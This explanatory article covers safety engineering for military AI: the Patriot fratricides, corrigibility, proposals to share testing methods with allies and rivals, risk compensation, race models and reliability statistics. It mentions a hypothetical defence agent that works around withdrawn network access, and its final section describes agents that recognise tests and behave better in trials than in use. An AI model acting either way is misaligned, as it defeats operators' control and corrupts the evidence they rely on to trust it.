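# Funding and sharing safety engineering for military AI

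## What does it mean to fund and share safety engineering for military AI?

Safety engineering means designing, testing and operating a system in ways that keep it from causing unintended harm. In military artificial intelligence (AI), it applies to software that recognises targets, steers drones, sorts intelligence and drafts plans. Several commissions, officials and researchers have proposed that governments fund better safety methods and share them with other governments. Most versions of the proposal would share them with allies, and some would include rivals as well. The proposal starts from the fact that states are building these systems, and that an accident with one can kill the wrong people or start a fight that neither side wanted. It leaves open whether anyone should build them.

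Accidents with automated weapons predate modern AI, and one of them has an unusually full public record. On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system in which a radar tracks objects, a computer classifies them, and launchers fire interceptor missiles. The computer had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

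The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. The computer's classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The battery sent a coded "friend or foe" query and got no answer, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. A simpler, unencrypted query might have helped, but the battery had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.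 The Board judged that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. The junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

A second shooting followed within weeks. Hawley (2017), the engineering psychologist who led the US Army's work on operator vigilance after the two incidents, describes how it happened in *Patriot Wars*. In response to the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. A battalion-level officer told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic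 missile and hit a US Navy F-18.

### Reliability, corrigibility and interpretability

Discussions of AI safety turn on three properties, and the Patriot record is a fair place to try them out.

Reliability is how often a system does what it was specified to do, under the conditions in which it is used. The conditions matter as much as the frequency. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for Iraq, where nine ballistic missile engagements took place among some 41,000 coalition flights. The two wrong shootings look tolerable as a share of flights, at about one in 20,000, but not as a share of engagements, at two of 11 by Hawley's count. In the Tornado's case, the system failed to do what the army had bought it for, which was to hit missiles and spare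 friendly aircraft, although the computer was arguably perfectly reliable in that it applied its criteria correctly.

A system is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it, retask it or shut it down without resisting or working around them. Nate Soares and colleagues defined a corrigible system in 2015 as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" (quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, 2020). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates their four conditions: the system tolerates or helps attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

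Patriot never resisted human control. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have held their fire but had no reason to. The F-18 is a better example of a control problem, because the controls themselves were misleading, with one order both readying a launcher and releasing it. The US military's principle for such cases is that AI should be "governable", which the Department of Defense (2020) says includes "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This describes an off switch, which covers roughly the first of the four conditions and is most of what a missile battery needs. But suppose an AI agent is defending a military network and its operator withdraws its access to one part of it. A corrigible agent would stop working there. If the agent instead treated the lost access as another fault to work around, its off switch would not work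 in practice.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out why an AI system behaves as it does, from its internals or its behaviour. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's operators saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. The icons did not show the reasons for those conclusions. After 2003 the Army began teaching trainees to query the system to check a classification, which is a modest form of interpretability. The investigators could learn more than the crew had, because the classification criteria were written by people and others could read them afterwards and see that they were too broad.

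All three properties were weak in 2003, reliability most of all, though a good part of the failure lay outside the computer, in missing codes, missing radios and a training habit. A system can also have one property and lack another. An image classifier may pass every trial, and so seem reliable, while nobody can tell which features it relies on. A drone that asks its operator before each strike is easy to stop, but it may still propose the wrong target half the time. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from around 1990 that seeks out enemy radars, is simple enough to understand and fairly predictable, but it needs no operator after launch. Funding work on one property therefore does not secure the others. In use, though, the properties depend on each other. An off switch protects people only if the operator notices that something is wrong, and in the Tornado's case the operators had a minute to decide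 and an icon on a screen to judge by.

### Which systems the proposal concerns

Target recognition software, the most familiar kind of military AI, finds and labels objects in images or other sensor data. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) cites its use for choosing targets in Ukraine and Iran. It also describes a US strike on an Iranian school in which an algorithm reportedly identified the target from allegedly outdated data, and human reviewers missed the error. If that account is correct, a better image classifier would not have helped, because the faults were in the data and the human review.

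Autonomous drones go further and act on what they recognise. The Pentagon defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the Russian V2U, in use since February 2025, as a reported example. It contrasts the V2U with the American Altius drone, which could carry out a whole mission by itself but, at least as its maker described it in 2023, needs an operator to approve each engagement. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous thus depends partly on what its owner permits. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war.

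Decision-support systems, such as the US Project Maven, merge intelligence, rank options and give advice, but they do not fire weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) counts them among the systems that need oversight, because users often defer to flawed recommendations, especially when time is short.

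The newest kind is the language-model agent, a program that uses a text-generating model to plan and carry out a task in several steps. The Pentagon announced a network of such agents in June 2026. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the network will scan intelligence systems continuously and offer commanders options within seconds, while people will still make the targeting decisions. US Army Cyber Command is also giving agents roles in defending and attacking networks. Its commander said in October that a human checks all of this work for now and that the command will give the agents more autonomy as they prove reliable (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026).

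These systems differ from Patriot in ways that make each of the three properties harder to achieve. Their behaviour comes largely from training data, whereas Patriot's came from written rules. As a result, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, their performance can fall sharply outside the conditions of training, sometimes because of changes that a person would think irrelevant, and it can drift after deployment. Engineers call the gap between the conditions of training or testing and those of use "distribution shift". Hawley called Patriot "brittle" too, but the RAF's Board could identify the over-broad criteria in its rules, whereas a neural network contains no list of criteria to inspect.

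Agents add a second difficulty, since correcting one means interrupting a chain of actions already under way. The human role is also changing. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without public notice, and now foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. By December it was working to deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

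Hawley's experience gives reason to doubt that monitoring will be enough. He argues that people are very poor at staying watchful for long periods, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He is generalising mainly from one weapon, though he has 35 years of experience with it.

### Paying for methods and spreading them

A government could adopt either half of the proposal alone. It could fund research into test methods, dependable shutdown and tools for inspecting models, and keep the results to itself. Or it could share what it already has without any new spending. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give a reason to do both. They argue that current certification procedures developed around conventional weapons and offer little clarity on measures specific to AI. If they are right, there is not yet much finished work to share, so the funding has to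 come first.

A government can share safety engineering in four forms. The simplest is a concept, such as the rule that no single order should both ready a launcher and fire it, which one officer can explain to another in a minute. One state can also explain the principle of the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, and leave another state to build its own.

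A document or standard, such as a test protocol or an accident report, conveys more information. British and American investigators exchanged witness statements and other evidence in 2003, and the RAF's Board acknowledged that it could not have formed such an accurate picture without the US Army's help. But documents are easy to ignore. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning against the way the Army planned to use Patriot's automatic mode. Twelve years later, a specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is describing his own paper, but by his account the warning went unheeded within a single army, where no border or secrecy rule stood in the way.

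Software tools, such as a simulator that feeds operators false tracks or a program that monitors a model for drift, are useful sooner. The recipient also learns more from them about how the sender tests its own weapons. Trained people share the most know-how, because they bring tacit knowledge, which documents leave out and people pass on by working together. The RAF's Board seems to have recognized this. Besides sending its report to the Americans, it wanted British liaison officers at US Central Command to follow up on what the Americans did about their own report.

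Who receives safety engineering matters as much as the form it takes. Allies already exchange a good deal. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. That deal is about capability, and Cole and Wilkinson still see a need for mandatory testing and other guardrails in Britain, so an agreement to share military AI does not necessarily cover its safety engineering. A government can also share safety engineering with all states, either by publishing a method or through an open body such as the voluntary consortium that Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose, which would write and revise validation standards. Rivals can read anything published, so a government needs to deal with them separately only when it wants to give them something it would not publish, or wants something in return.

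Safety engineering changes how a state's weapons behave, whereas arms control usually bans or limits the weapons themselves or their use. The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty against fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but as Just Security recounts, states have not agreed on one, partly because they cannot agree on what the term covers. Better engineering would not satisfy everyone who wants that treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls such weapons "morally repugnant", an objection that would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. The AI company Anthropic, which fell out with the Pentagon over the use of its models, objected partly on the grounds that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Research on reliability could in time remove that part of its objection.

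A state can pursue both bans and shared safety engineering. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want binding bans on AI in nuclear launch decisions and on AI that commands soldiers, and voluntary shared standards for much of the rest. Under those standards, each government would test its own systems and disclose nothing sensitive. A safety method can work without any promise from a rival, provided the rival finds it worth using, whereas a ban works only if the rival gives up something it may want, and other states will want to check that it has.

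## Why would a state help others make their military AI safer?

People who propose that states share safety methods with rivals argue mostly from the sharing state's self-interest. Some accidents with another country's weapons would hurt the state that could have prevented them, or draw it into a war. But a safety method also makes the rival's weapons work better, which is why the rival would accept it and why a state might withhold it. An army whose drones stray or shoot the wrong people is a weaker enemy.

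### Who has proposed it

The proposal with the most official standing comes from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) recounts that Congress created the Commission to find ways for the United States to keep its technological advantage. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of the Commission's March 2021 final report, recommends that the Defense and Energy departments fund research on features that stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming an advanced autonomous weapon. The commissioners add that, if appropriate, "these methods could be shared with Russia and China", and perhaps with other countries. NSCAI's web summary of the chapter keeps the recommendation about the features but omits the sentence about sharing them.

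The commissioners qualified the idea in an endnote. Their precedent was the permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on nuclear weapons, but they were not sure that AI had an equivalent technology, one that would reduce the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation without making the weapon much better at fighting. If somebody developed one, they wrote, the United States would have to consider cooperation case by case.

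This offer is narrow because a lock only prevents unauthorized use, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was authorized to fire. For the problem that crew faced, the Commission proposed that the United States and its allies write common standards for developing, testing and using autonomous weapons. It also proposed talks with Russia and China, in which American officials would explain how unsafe systems could start a conflict and urge rigorous testing. The three countries might also agree to build in "automated escalation tripwires", which would stop a system from escalating in certain situations unless a human approved.

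The Commission also wanted research on ways to show another country that a weapon works as intended without revealing how its owner would use it. It suggested, for example, that weapons keep authenticated records of their operation, which foreign inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a breach of an agreement.

According to Klare, outside arms control experts met the Commission's representatives in November 2020 and pressed for the tripwires, human control of nuclear decisions, and talks with Russia and China. All three appeared in the final report in some form. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* criticized the report overall as a plan to race ahead but do so in an "ethical" fashion.

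Jason Matheny has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI", probably the best-known phrase in this debate. He was a member of the Commission, and the official record of Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021), *Final Report*, lists him as an author, so his call and the Commission's recommendation are not independent endorsements. In an endnote, the Commission doubts that the device he called for exists.

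*AI and International Stability* (2021), written by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, discusses confidence-building measures for military AI. The term dates from the Cold War and refers to steps, such as hotlines and advance notices, that make an unintended war less likely. Several of the measures listed directly concern testing. Leaders could stress its importance in public, and militaries could publish how they test AI without publishing what a given system can do. Governments could also agree on international standards or share civilian research on AI safety. Horowitz and Scharre offered these as ideas to examine and did not advocate any of them.

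They also proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres by their warships. The Commission took up the proposal and cited them. Horowitz had already made the general case with Kahn and Mahoney in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). A charity later paid for more work on it. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports a $100,000 grant to CNAS and a further $100,000 from another fund for a workshop. One participant thought people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems than in all the time before.

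In a 2019 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania had earlier argued for practical engagement among the great powers on AI safety. Matheny was the centre's founding director.

More recent proposals are more cautious about sharing technology. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) accepts that making rivals safer may again serve American security, but recommends discussing risk management protocols or incident reporting as a safer option than technical matters. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, repeats the call for an incidents agreement, now as a forum where militaries would share information about deploying systems that use machine learning.

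Some of the same people are behind several of these proposals. Horowitz contributed to three of them, the Commission borrowed from one of those three, and Matheny had become RAND's chief executive by the time RAND published its paper. The proposals also offer less to less friendly states, with joint standards for allies and protocols and talks for China. Only the Commission proposes offering a rival working technology, a lock that nobody has built.

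### The argument from accidents

The argument starts from the claim that other countries test their weapons badly. NSCAI found "little evidence" that competitors had procedures as rigorous as the American ones. It noted that Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria, and that neither Russia nor China had published anything like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The Syrian deployment is real evidence for the claim, but the lack of published directives is weaker evidence, because the Commission says that Russian and Chinese procedures are "secret, if they exist at all", and a secret test programme could still be rigorous.

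The Commission was much more confident about the United States, judging that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure that the autonomous weapons it fielded were safe and reliable. A Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012, requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before it enters service. It also requires new tests whenever a change alters how the system operates. Lawyers review each weapon and advise commanders on its use.

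It seems safer to say that the United States has a more open testing system than its rivals, which is worth sharing, than that it has a sufficient one. The Commission's judgement, which would mean that the danger lies abroad, is about procedures, and its report recommends in another chapter that the Pentagon adapt its testing policies and capabilities for AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that no country's certification procedures yet deal properly with AI. Patriot also went through an established procurement system, and its worst faults came to light in a war. The Commission was writing in 2021, before armies began giving work to language-model agents.

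The accidents will also affect other states. Militaries already fly drones in places where rival forces meet, and the CNAS paper mentions incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. A drone can do harm there without firing, for instance by crossing a border. If it has lost its communications link, its owner may be unable to recall it. Human forces have the same weakness to some degree. Britain and the United States fought the Battle of New Orleans after they had signed a peace treaty, because the news travelled slowly. An autonomous submarine could likewise keep fighting after a war had ended, for as long as it stayed out of contact.

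Autonomous systems also lack the judgement that soldiers use when their orders do not fit the situation. One example from CNAS is an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, which a person can follow but a program will handle by whatever rules it has. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an AI border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends doing so, even though nothing in the system has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

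The other side must then work out whether, for example, a drone that fired on its troops was following an order, malfunctioning, or running as programmed in a situation its designers had not foreseen. International stability depends partly on being able to tell accidental from intentional escalation, as Lawfare points out, and an autonomous system makes this harder because outsiders can't see its programming. Speed adds to the difficulty, because officials have less time to telephone each other when both sides' machines react within seconds.

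A state that would be harmed by an accident with a rival's weapon has a selfish reason to help prevent it. The best illustration is a false alarm in 1983 that did not involve AI. A Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and reported it as one. Horowitz uses the case to show the danger of trusting such a machine completely. It also shows why a rival's reliability can be worth paying for, since the fault was in a Soviet computer but many of the people it could have killed were Americans.

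Machine learning would not necessarily improve such a system. As Horowitz notes, there is no large set of real nuclear attacks to train on, so its developers would have to use simulated ones, and the system might fail on something the simulations left out.

Testing takes time, and a government that expects its rival to deploy first has a reason to cut it short. The rival can reason the same way, so both may field systems that neither trusts. The CNAS paper calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety. It suggests that similar pressure may have hurried poison gas into the First World War, and describes how Germany in the Second diverted money to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters that did not mature until after the war. Robert Work, who later became the Commission's vice chair, asked how the United States should respond if competitors' machines decided faster, "even if they're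 bad".

Shared safety engineering could ease this pressure by making testing quicker, so that a careful state loses less time, and by giving each side some reason to believe that the other is testing too. It is less certain how strong this pressure is. The same CNAS paper, written in 2021, calls fears of an AI arms race "overblown" and says that military spending on AI was modest at the time and that armed forces have their own strong reasons to want weapons that work. Militaries have since adopted AI much more widely.

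Horowitz adds that the more confident a nuclear-armed state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less it needs to gamble on fast, poorly understood AI. If he is right, a government worried about a rival's automated launch system might gain more from not threatening the rival's retaliatory forces than from sending it a testing manual.

This argument rests partly on good evidence and partly on conjecture. Mistaken shootings, false alarms and drone incidents have happened, but no military AI accident has caused a war. Horowitz says the evidence needed for an empirical assessment in the nuclear field does not exist yet. Agreements also don't always prevent the incidents they cover. The United States and China signed understandings on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but the incidents continued.

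The argument also applies mainly to accidents that could hit a state's own people or pull it into a fight. It gives a state little selfish reason to prevent a rival's air defences from shooting down the rival's own aircraft, as Patriot did to American and British ones. A government might still want to prevent that, or to protect civilians in a third country, but it would have to defend the expense on humanitarian grounds.

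### How a safety method can lead to more accidents

People who have a safeguard may take more risks because of it, which economists and safety researchers call risk compensation. This is the most serious objection to the proposal because it can apply even when the shared method works.

The expected number of accidents is the number of uses multiplied by the accident rate per use, so halving the rate reduces the expected number of accidents only if use less than doubles. Suppose a navy sends out 1,000 autonomous patrols a year, and one in 200 ends in a dangerous incident. It should expect five incidents a year. If a better test method halves the rate to one in 400, the navy should expect two or three incidents from the same number of patrols. But if it responds to the lower rate by sending out 2,000 patrols, it should expect five again, and with 3,000 it should expect seven or eight.

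If a method removes a fraction *r* of the accidents per use, the total number of accidents returns to its original level when use grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*).

| Reduction in accidents per use | Growth in use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Small improvements in reliability are therefore the easiest to cancel. If a modest gain persuades a government to buy 50% more drones, accidents will increase, whereas a tenfold gain would be hard to cancel by buying more. The calculation also assumes that the new patrols are like the old ones. If greater confidence leads the navy to send drones into busier waters, where conditions differ from those in the tests, the accident rate itself will rise.

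Militaries may use AI more as it becomes more reliable. US Army Cyber Command, for example, has said it will give its AI agents more autonomy as they prove reliable. That policy is sensible for a single command, but it also means that every improvement in reliability increases exposure to the agents' remaining failures.

Supervision can also decline, and accidents may then increase even if use doesn't. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people first overestimate a technology and stop looking for its errors, then later may underestimate it as it improves. They supervise it properly only when their beliefs about it match its performance. He warns that improved capabilities can make nuclear systems safer in some cases but lead to overconfidence and accidents in others.

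Suppose an early-warning system produces ten false alarms a year, and its watch officers catch nine and pass one up the chain of command. Engineers then halve the false alarms to five, but the officers come to trust the system and catch only 70% of them. An average of 1.5 false alarms a year now get through, 50% more than before the system was improved. A method that improves the system without changing its operators' training could have this effect, and the Army's experience with Patriot suggests that militaries do neglect the training.

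Another version of the objection concerns the decision to go to war. The CNAS paper suggests that AI and robotic forces could change how much risk policymakers will accept, because fewer of their own soldiers are in danger or because the weapons seem more precise. Simmons-Edler and colleagues likewise list lower barriers to high-risk escalation among the dangers of wide access to AI weapons. Accident counts would miss this effect, since a government that starts a war because it trusts its drones has not had an accident. The CNAS paper acknowledges that leaders could instead grow more careful if they come to see AI as uniquely dangerous. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

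Helping a rival improve its testing could also help it field more reliable, and therefore more effective, weapons. The CNAS report calls this an overarching concern about every measure of this kind. A government would have to weigh the danger of a rival's better weapons against that of its unsafe ones, and the report does not say which is greater. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) focuses on the same concern and looks for ways to limit the risks of cooperation.

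Defenders of sharing can reasonably reply that safety is only one influence on how often a military uses a weapon, alongside budgets, factories and the course of a war. According to the CNAS paper, militaries arguably treat the risk of accidents as less important than the risk of falling behind. If so, an army at war will use its drones whether or not they are safe, and lowering the accident rate is almost entirely beneficial. But a military that cares so little about accidents may not bother to adopt the safety method unless it also helps it win.

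Extra use of military AI may also replace something worse. NSCAI argues that if rules made guided autonomous weapons too cumbersome, commanders might turn to unguided ones that harm more civilians. It cites a study of Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the incidents where US forces caused civilian casualties. Better target recognition could prevent some of those incidents. On this view, the right measure is total harm, including harm from whatever the military would otherwise have used. The point is fair, but it applies to weapons that replace others, not to patrols that nobody would have sent before.

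A transferring state could also favour methods that give recipients little reason to use military AI more. A shared procedure for reporting incidents, for example, does not obviously make anyone want to buy more drones. Risk compensation is therefore a reason to choose methods carefully and to monitor how a recipient's use changes. Calculations alone cannot establish how large the effect will be in any particular navy.

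### What a race does to safety knowledge

Formal models of technology races treat carelessness as something each side chooses in response to the other. The best-known, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, but its logic applies to other races too. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The fastest team wins, and the fewer precautions it has taken, the more likely its system is to cause a disaster that ruins everybody. *Racing to the Precipice* shows that the danger can grow with the number of teams and the hostility between them. Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that it also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

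A small example with two sides shows how this works. Precautions range from 0, which makes disaster certain, to 1, which rules it out. Full precautions reduce a side's speed by one unit, and one side starts 0.4 units ahead. Each side values its own victory at 1, a safe victory by the other at 0.5, and a disaster at 0.

Suppose the leader sets its precautions at 0.8, leaving a 20 per cent chance of disaster. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own precautions to just under 0.4, which would give it about a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth 1. If it stays behind, it has an 80 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.4, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. It would gain if the leader were any more careful, so 0.8 is the most careful the leader can be without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

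The original model doesn't include giving both sides a new safety method, but its rules imply what would happen, and the result depends on the kind of method. One kind lets a side take full precautions while losing only half a unit of speed. The leader can then take all of them. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its precautions below 0.2, for a 20 per cent chance of something worth 1, whereas staying behind guarantees it something worth 0.5. The chance of disaster falls from 20 per cent to zero.

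Suppose instead that the method halves the danger of skipping precautions but makes them no less burdensome. If nobody changed their behaviour, the chance of disaster would fall to 10 per cent. But overtaking is now much more attractive. A follower that cuts its precautions to 0.4 has a 70 per cent chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.7 to it, compared with 0.45 if it stays behind. To be sure of winning, the leader has to cut its own precautions to 0.4, the level at which even a follower taking no precautions could not pass it. The chance of disaster is then 30 per cent, higher than before anyone had the method.

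The numbers are chosen to make the point, and with different numbers the second method would reduce the danger. The model's assumptions also fit most military AI poorly. It assumes one finishing line and one prize, whereas armies adopt AI gradually and keep competing afterwards. It assumes a disaster would ruin everyone, which gives each side more reason to be careful than a state whose stray drone would mainly hurt somebody else. It also treats every precaution as a disadvantage, but in peacetime a well-tested weapon is usually a better weapon, as CNAS points out. To that extent, a military would adopt good test methods even if it weren't in a race.

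The distinction between the two kinds of method probably still holds despite these differences. A simulator that cuts a year of testing to six months makes it easier to test carefully, while a fail-safe that brings a malfunctioning drone down harmlessly makes it less dangerous to send out a poorly tested one. A government might want to share both, but with the fail-safe it would have more reason to ask what the recipient intends to stop doing.

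## How is a military AI system shown to be reliable?

To show that a system is reliable, a military first writes down the system's job and the conditions in which it will work. Its testers then run the system in those conditions and attack it as an enemy would. After the system enters service, they monitor it and retest it whenever something changes. They collect the results in an assurance case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

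Engineers check a system through verification, which establishes that it meets its specification, and validation, which establishes that a system meeting the specification does its job in the field without unacceptable risk. The Patriot computer that misclassified the Tornado would arguably have passed verification but failed validation.

### Writing down the conditions

The conditions in which a military system will be used are hard to specify in advance. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a driverless vehicle designed for fully marked American roads. An army may later need it in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left, or on roads with no markings. Such changes are normal in war. American crews, for example, worked out how to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb meant for buildings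 and other fixed targets. Human crews can adapt a weapon as they use it, but when the weapon is autonomous, testers have to show that the new use is safe.

Testers also face a huge number of possible conditions, because weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy tactics and friendly forces can each vary in many ways. The Department of Defense's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) puts the combinations in the billions to trillions. It therefore ties testing closely to the "concept of employment", the plan for how a force will use a system, so a narrower plan leaves less to test.

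Testers must also choose what to measure, and CNAS (2025) cautions that technical scores may not reflect performance in operations. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, cite an Israeli algorithm that reportedly used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians an attack would affect. It could have counted the phones perfectly and still produced a wrong estimate, because it did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none.

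Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, developers train a model on one dataset, tune it on a second and check it on a third, which they share with the testers. The testers withhold a fourth dataset from the developers. It shares no examples with the others and includes both familiar and unfamiliar cases. Without it, a developer could keep adjusting the model until it did well on the known test, and the score would be weak evidence of how the model handles anything new.

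### What a run of clean trials proves

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials with no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is nearly 3.

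| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years |

These are the minimum numbers of trials, and they are enough only if the system never fails during testing. With a single failure, testers need about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995 to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Even a system twice as reliable as required, with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. If engineers then repair the fault, they have a new system and strictly should start counting again.

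War provides too few trials to show that a system is reliable. Even if Patriot had completed all nine of its ballistic missile engagements in Iraq without a failure, that record would rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

The trials must also cover different conditions, because flying a drone over the same route 2,995 times in the same weather shows little about how it would perform on other routes. One way testers vary the conditions is combinatorial testing. If ten conditions each have two settings, such as day or night, there are 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair of settings at least once. This efficiently finds faults that two conditions cause together, but it can miss a fault that needs three. It also does not give a failure rate, because the tests are not a random sample of actual use.

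Simulation makes trials cheap. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes how testers could run a system's software through trillions of simulated scenarios, faster than real time, and move gradually to live trials. But the 3/*n* rule then gives an upper bound only on the failure rate in the simulator. To claim anything about the real world, testers have to compare the simulator with live trials, and those comparisons are again few and expensive.

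### When conditions change or an enemy interferes

The calculation holds only if the trials resemble actual use. Suppose a drone's target classifier errs once in 10,000 images in clear air and once in 50 in dust. If 1% of the test images contain dust, the overall error rate is about 1 in 3,300, and the classifier has a 40% chance of passing 2,995 trials without a mistake. On a campaign where 30% of the images contain dust, the same classifier would err about once in 165 images, roughly 20 times as often as in testing.

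This is a simple case of distribution shift, and testers can deal with it if they think to include dust. In 299 trials run only in dust, the classifier would almost certainly fail at least once. Conditions that nobody thought of are harder to test for. In a hypothetical example from the guidebook, a vision system has learned to stop a vehicle at a certain shade of red instead of at a stop sign. The vehicle would pass every trial in which the only red object was a stop sign. Tools that explain a model's behaviour might reveal the shortcut before it causes an accident, but an ordinary pass rate would not.

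An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for inputs that fool the system. Suppose one image in a million fools the classifier. A random test of 2,995 images has about a 0.3% chance of including one. But an enemy who finds a paint pattern that produces such images can put it on every truck. The failure rate for those trucks may then approach 100%, which would make the average over random trials nearly irrelevant.

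Testers therefore have to attack the system themselves. The Department of Defense's manual requires them to try to corrupt the system's data, deceive it with crafted inputs, and extract information by questioning it. Such tests can find weaknesses but can't show that none remain, and they depend on the testers' guesses about what the enemy will do.

Adversarial training tries to remove the weaknesses. For each training image, a program searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, and the model then trains on the altered image with the correct label. In symbols, training looks for the model settings *θ* that minimise the average of

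max over *δ* in *Δ* of *L*(*f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x* + *δ*), *y*)

where *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *f*<sub>*θ*</sub> the model, *L* the size of its error, and *δ* an alteration from the permitted set *Δ*.

The main limit of adversarial training is *Δ*, the set of changes that the engineers permit. If they permitted only faint changes to individual pixels, the training gives no assurance that the model can withstand camouflage netting or a decoy. Even within *Δ*, the search for changes that fool the model is usually approximate, so a more thorough attacker may find some that it missed. Adversarial training also needs much more computing and often makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. Militaries still have good reason to use it because it makes known attacks harder, but the model also needs testing against attacks that weren't included in its training.

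### Tests that a model may recognise

Language-model agents are also difficult to test because their input may contain signs that the task is a test. For example, a practice network may have invented company names, no ordinary traffic, and a suspiciously convenient password left in a file. If a model's training has linked such signs with careful behaviour, it may act more carefully in trials than in use, even without any plan to deceive.

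Suppose an agent passes 2,995 trials, but in 95% of them it behaved well because it picked up on signs that it was being tested. Only about 150 trials are then evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. The testers can't easily make this correction, because they don't know how many trials the agent recognised as tests.

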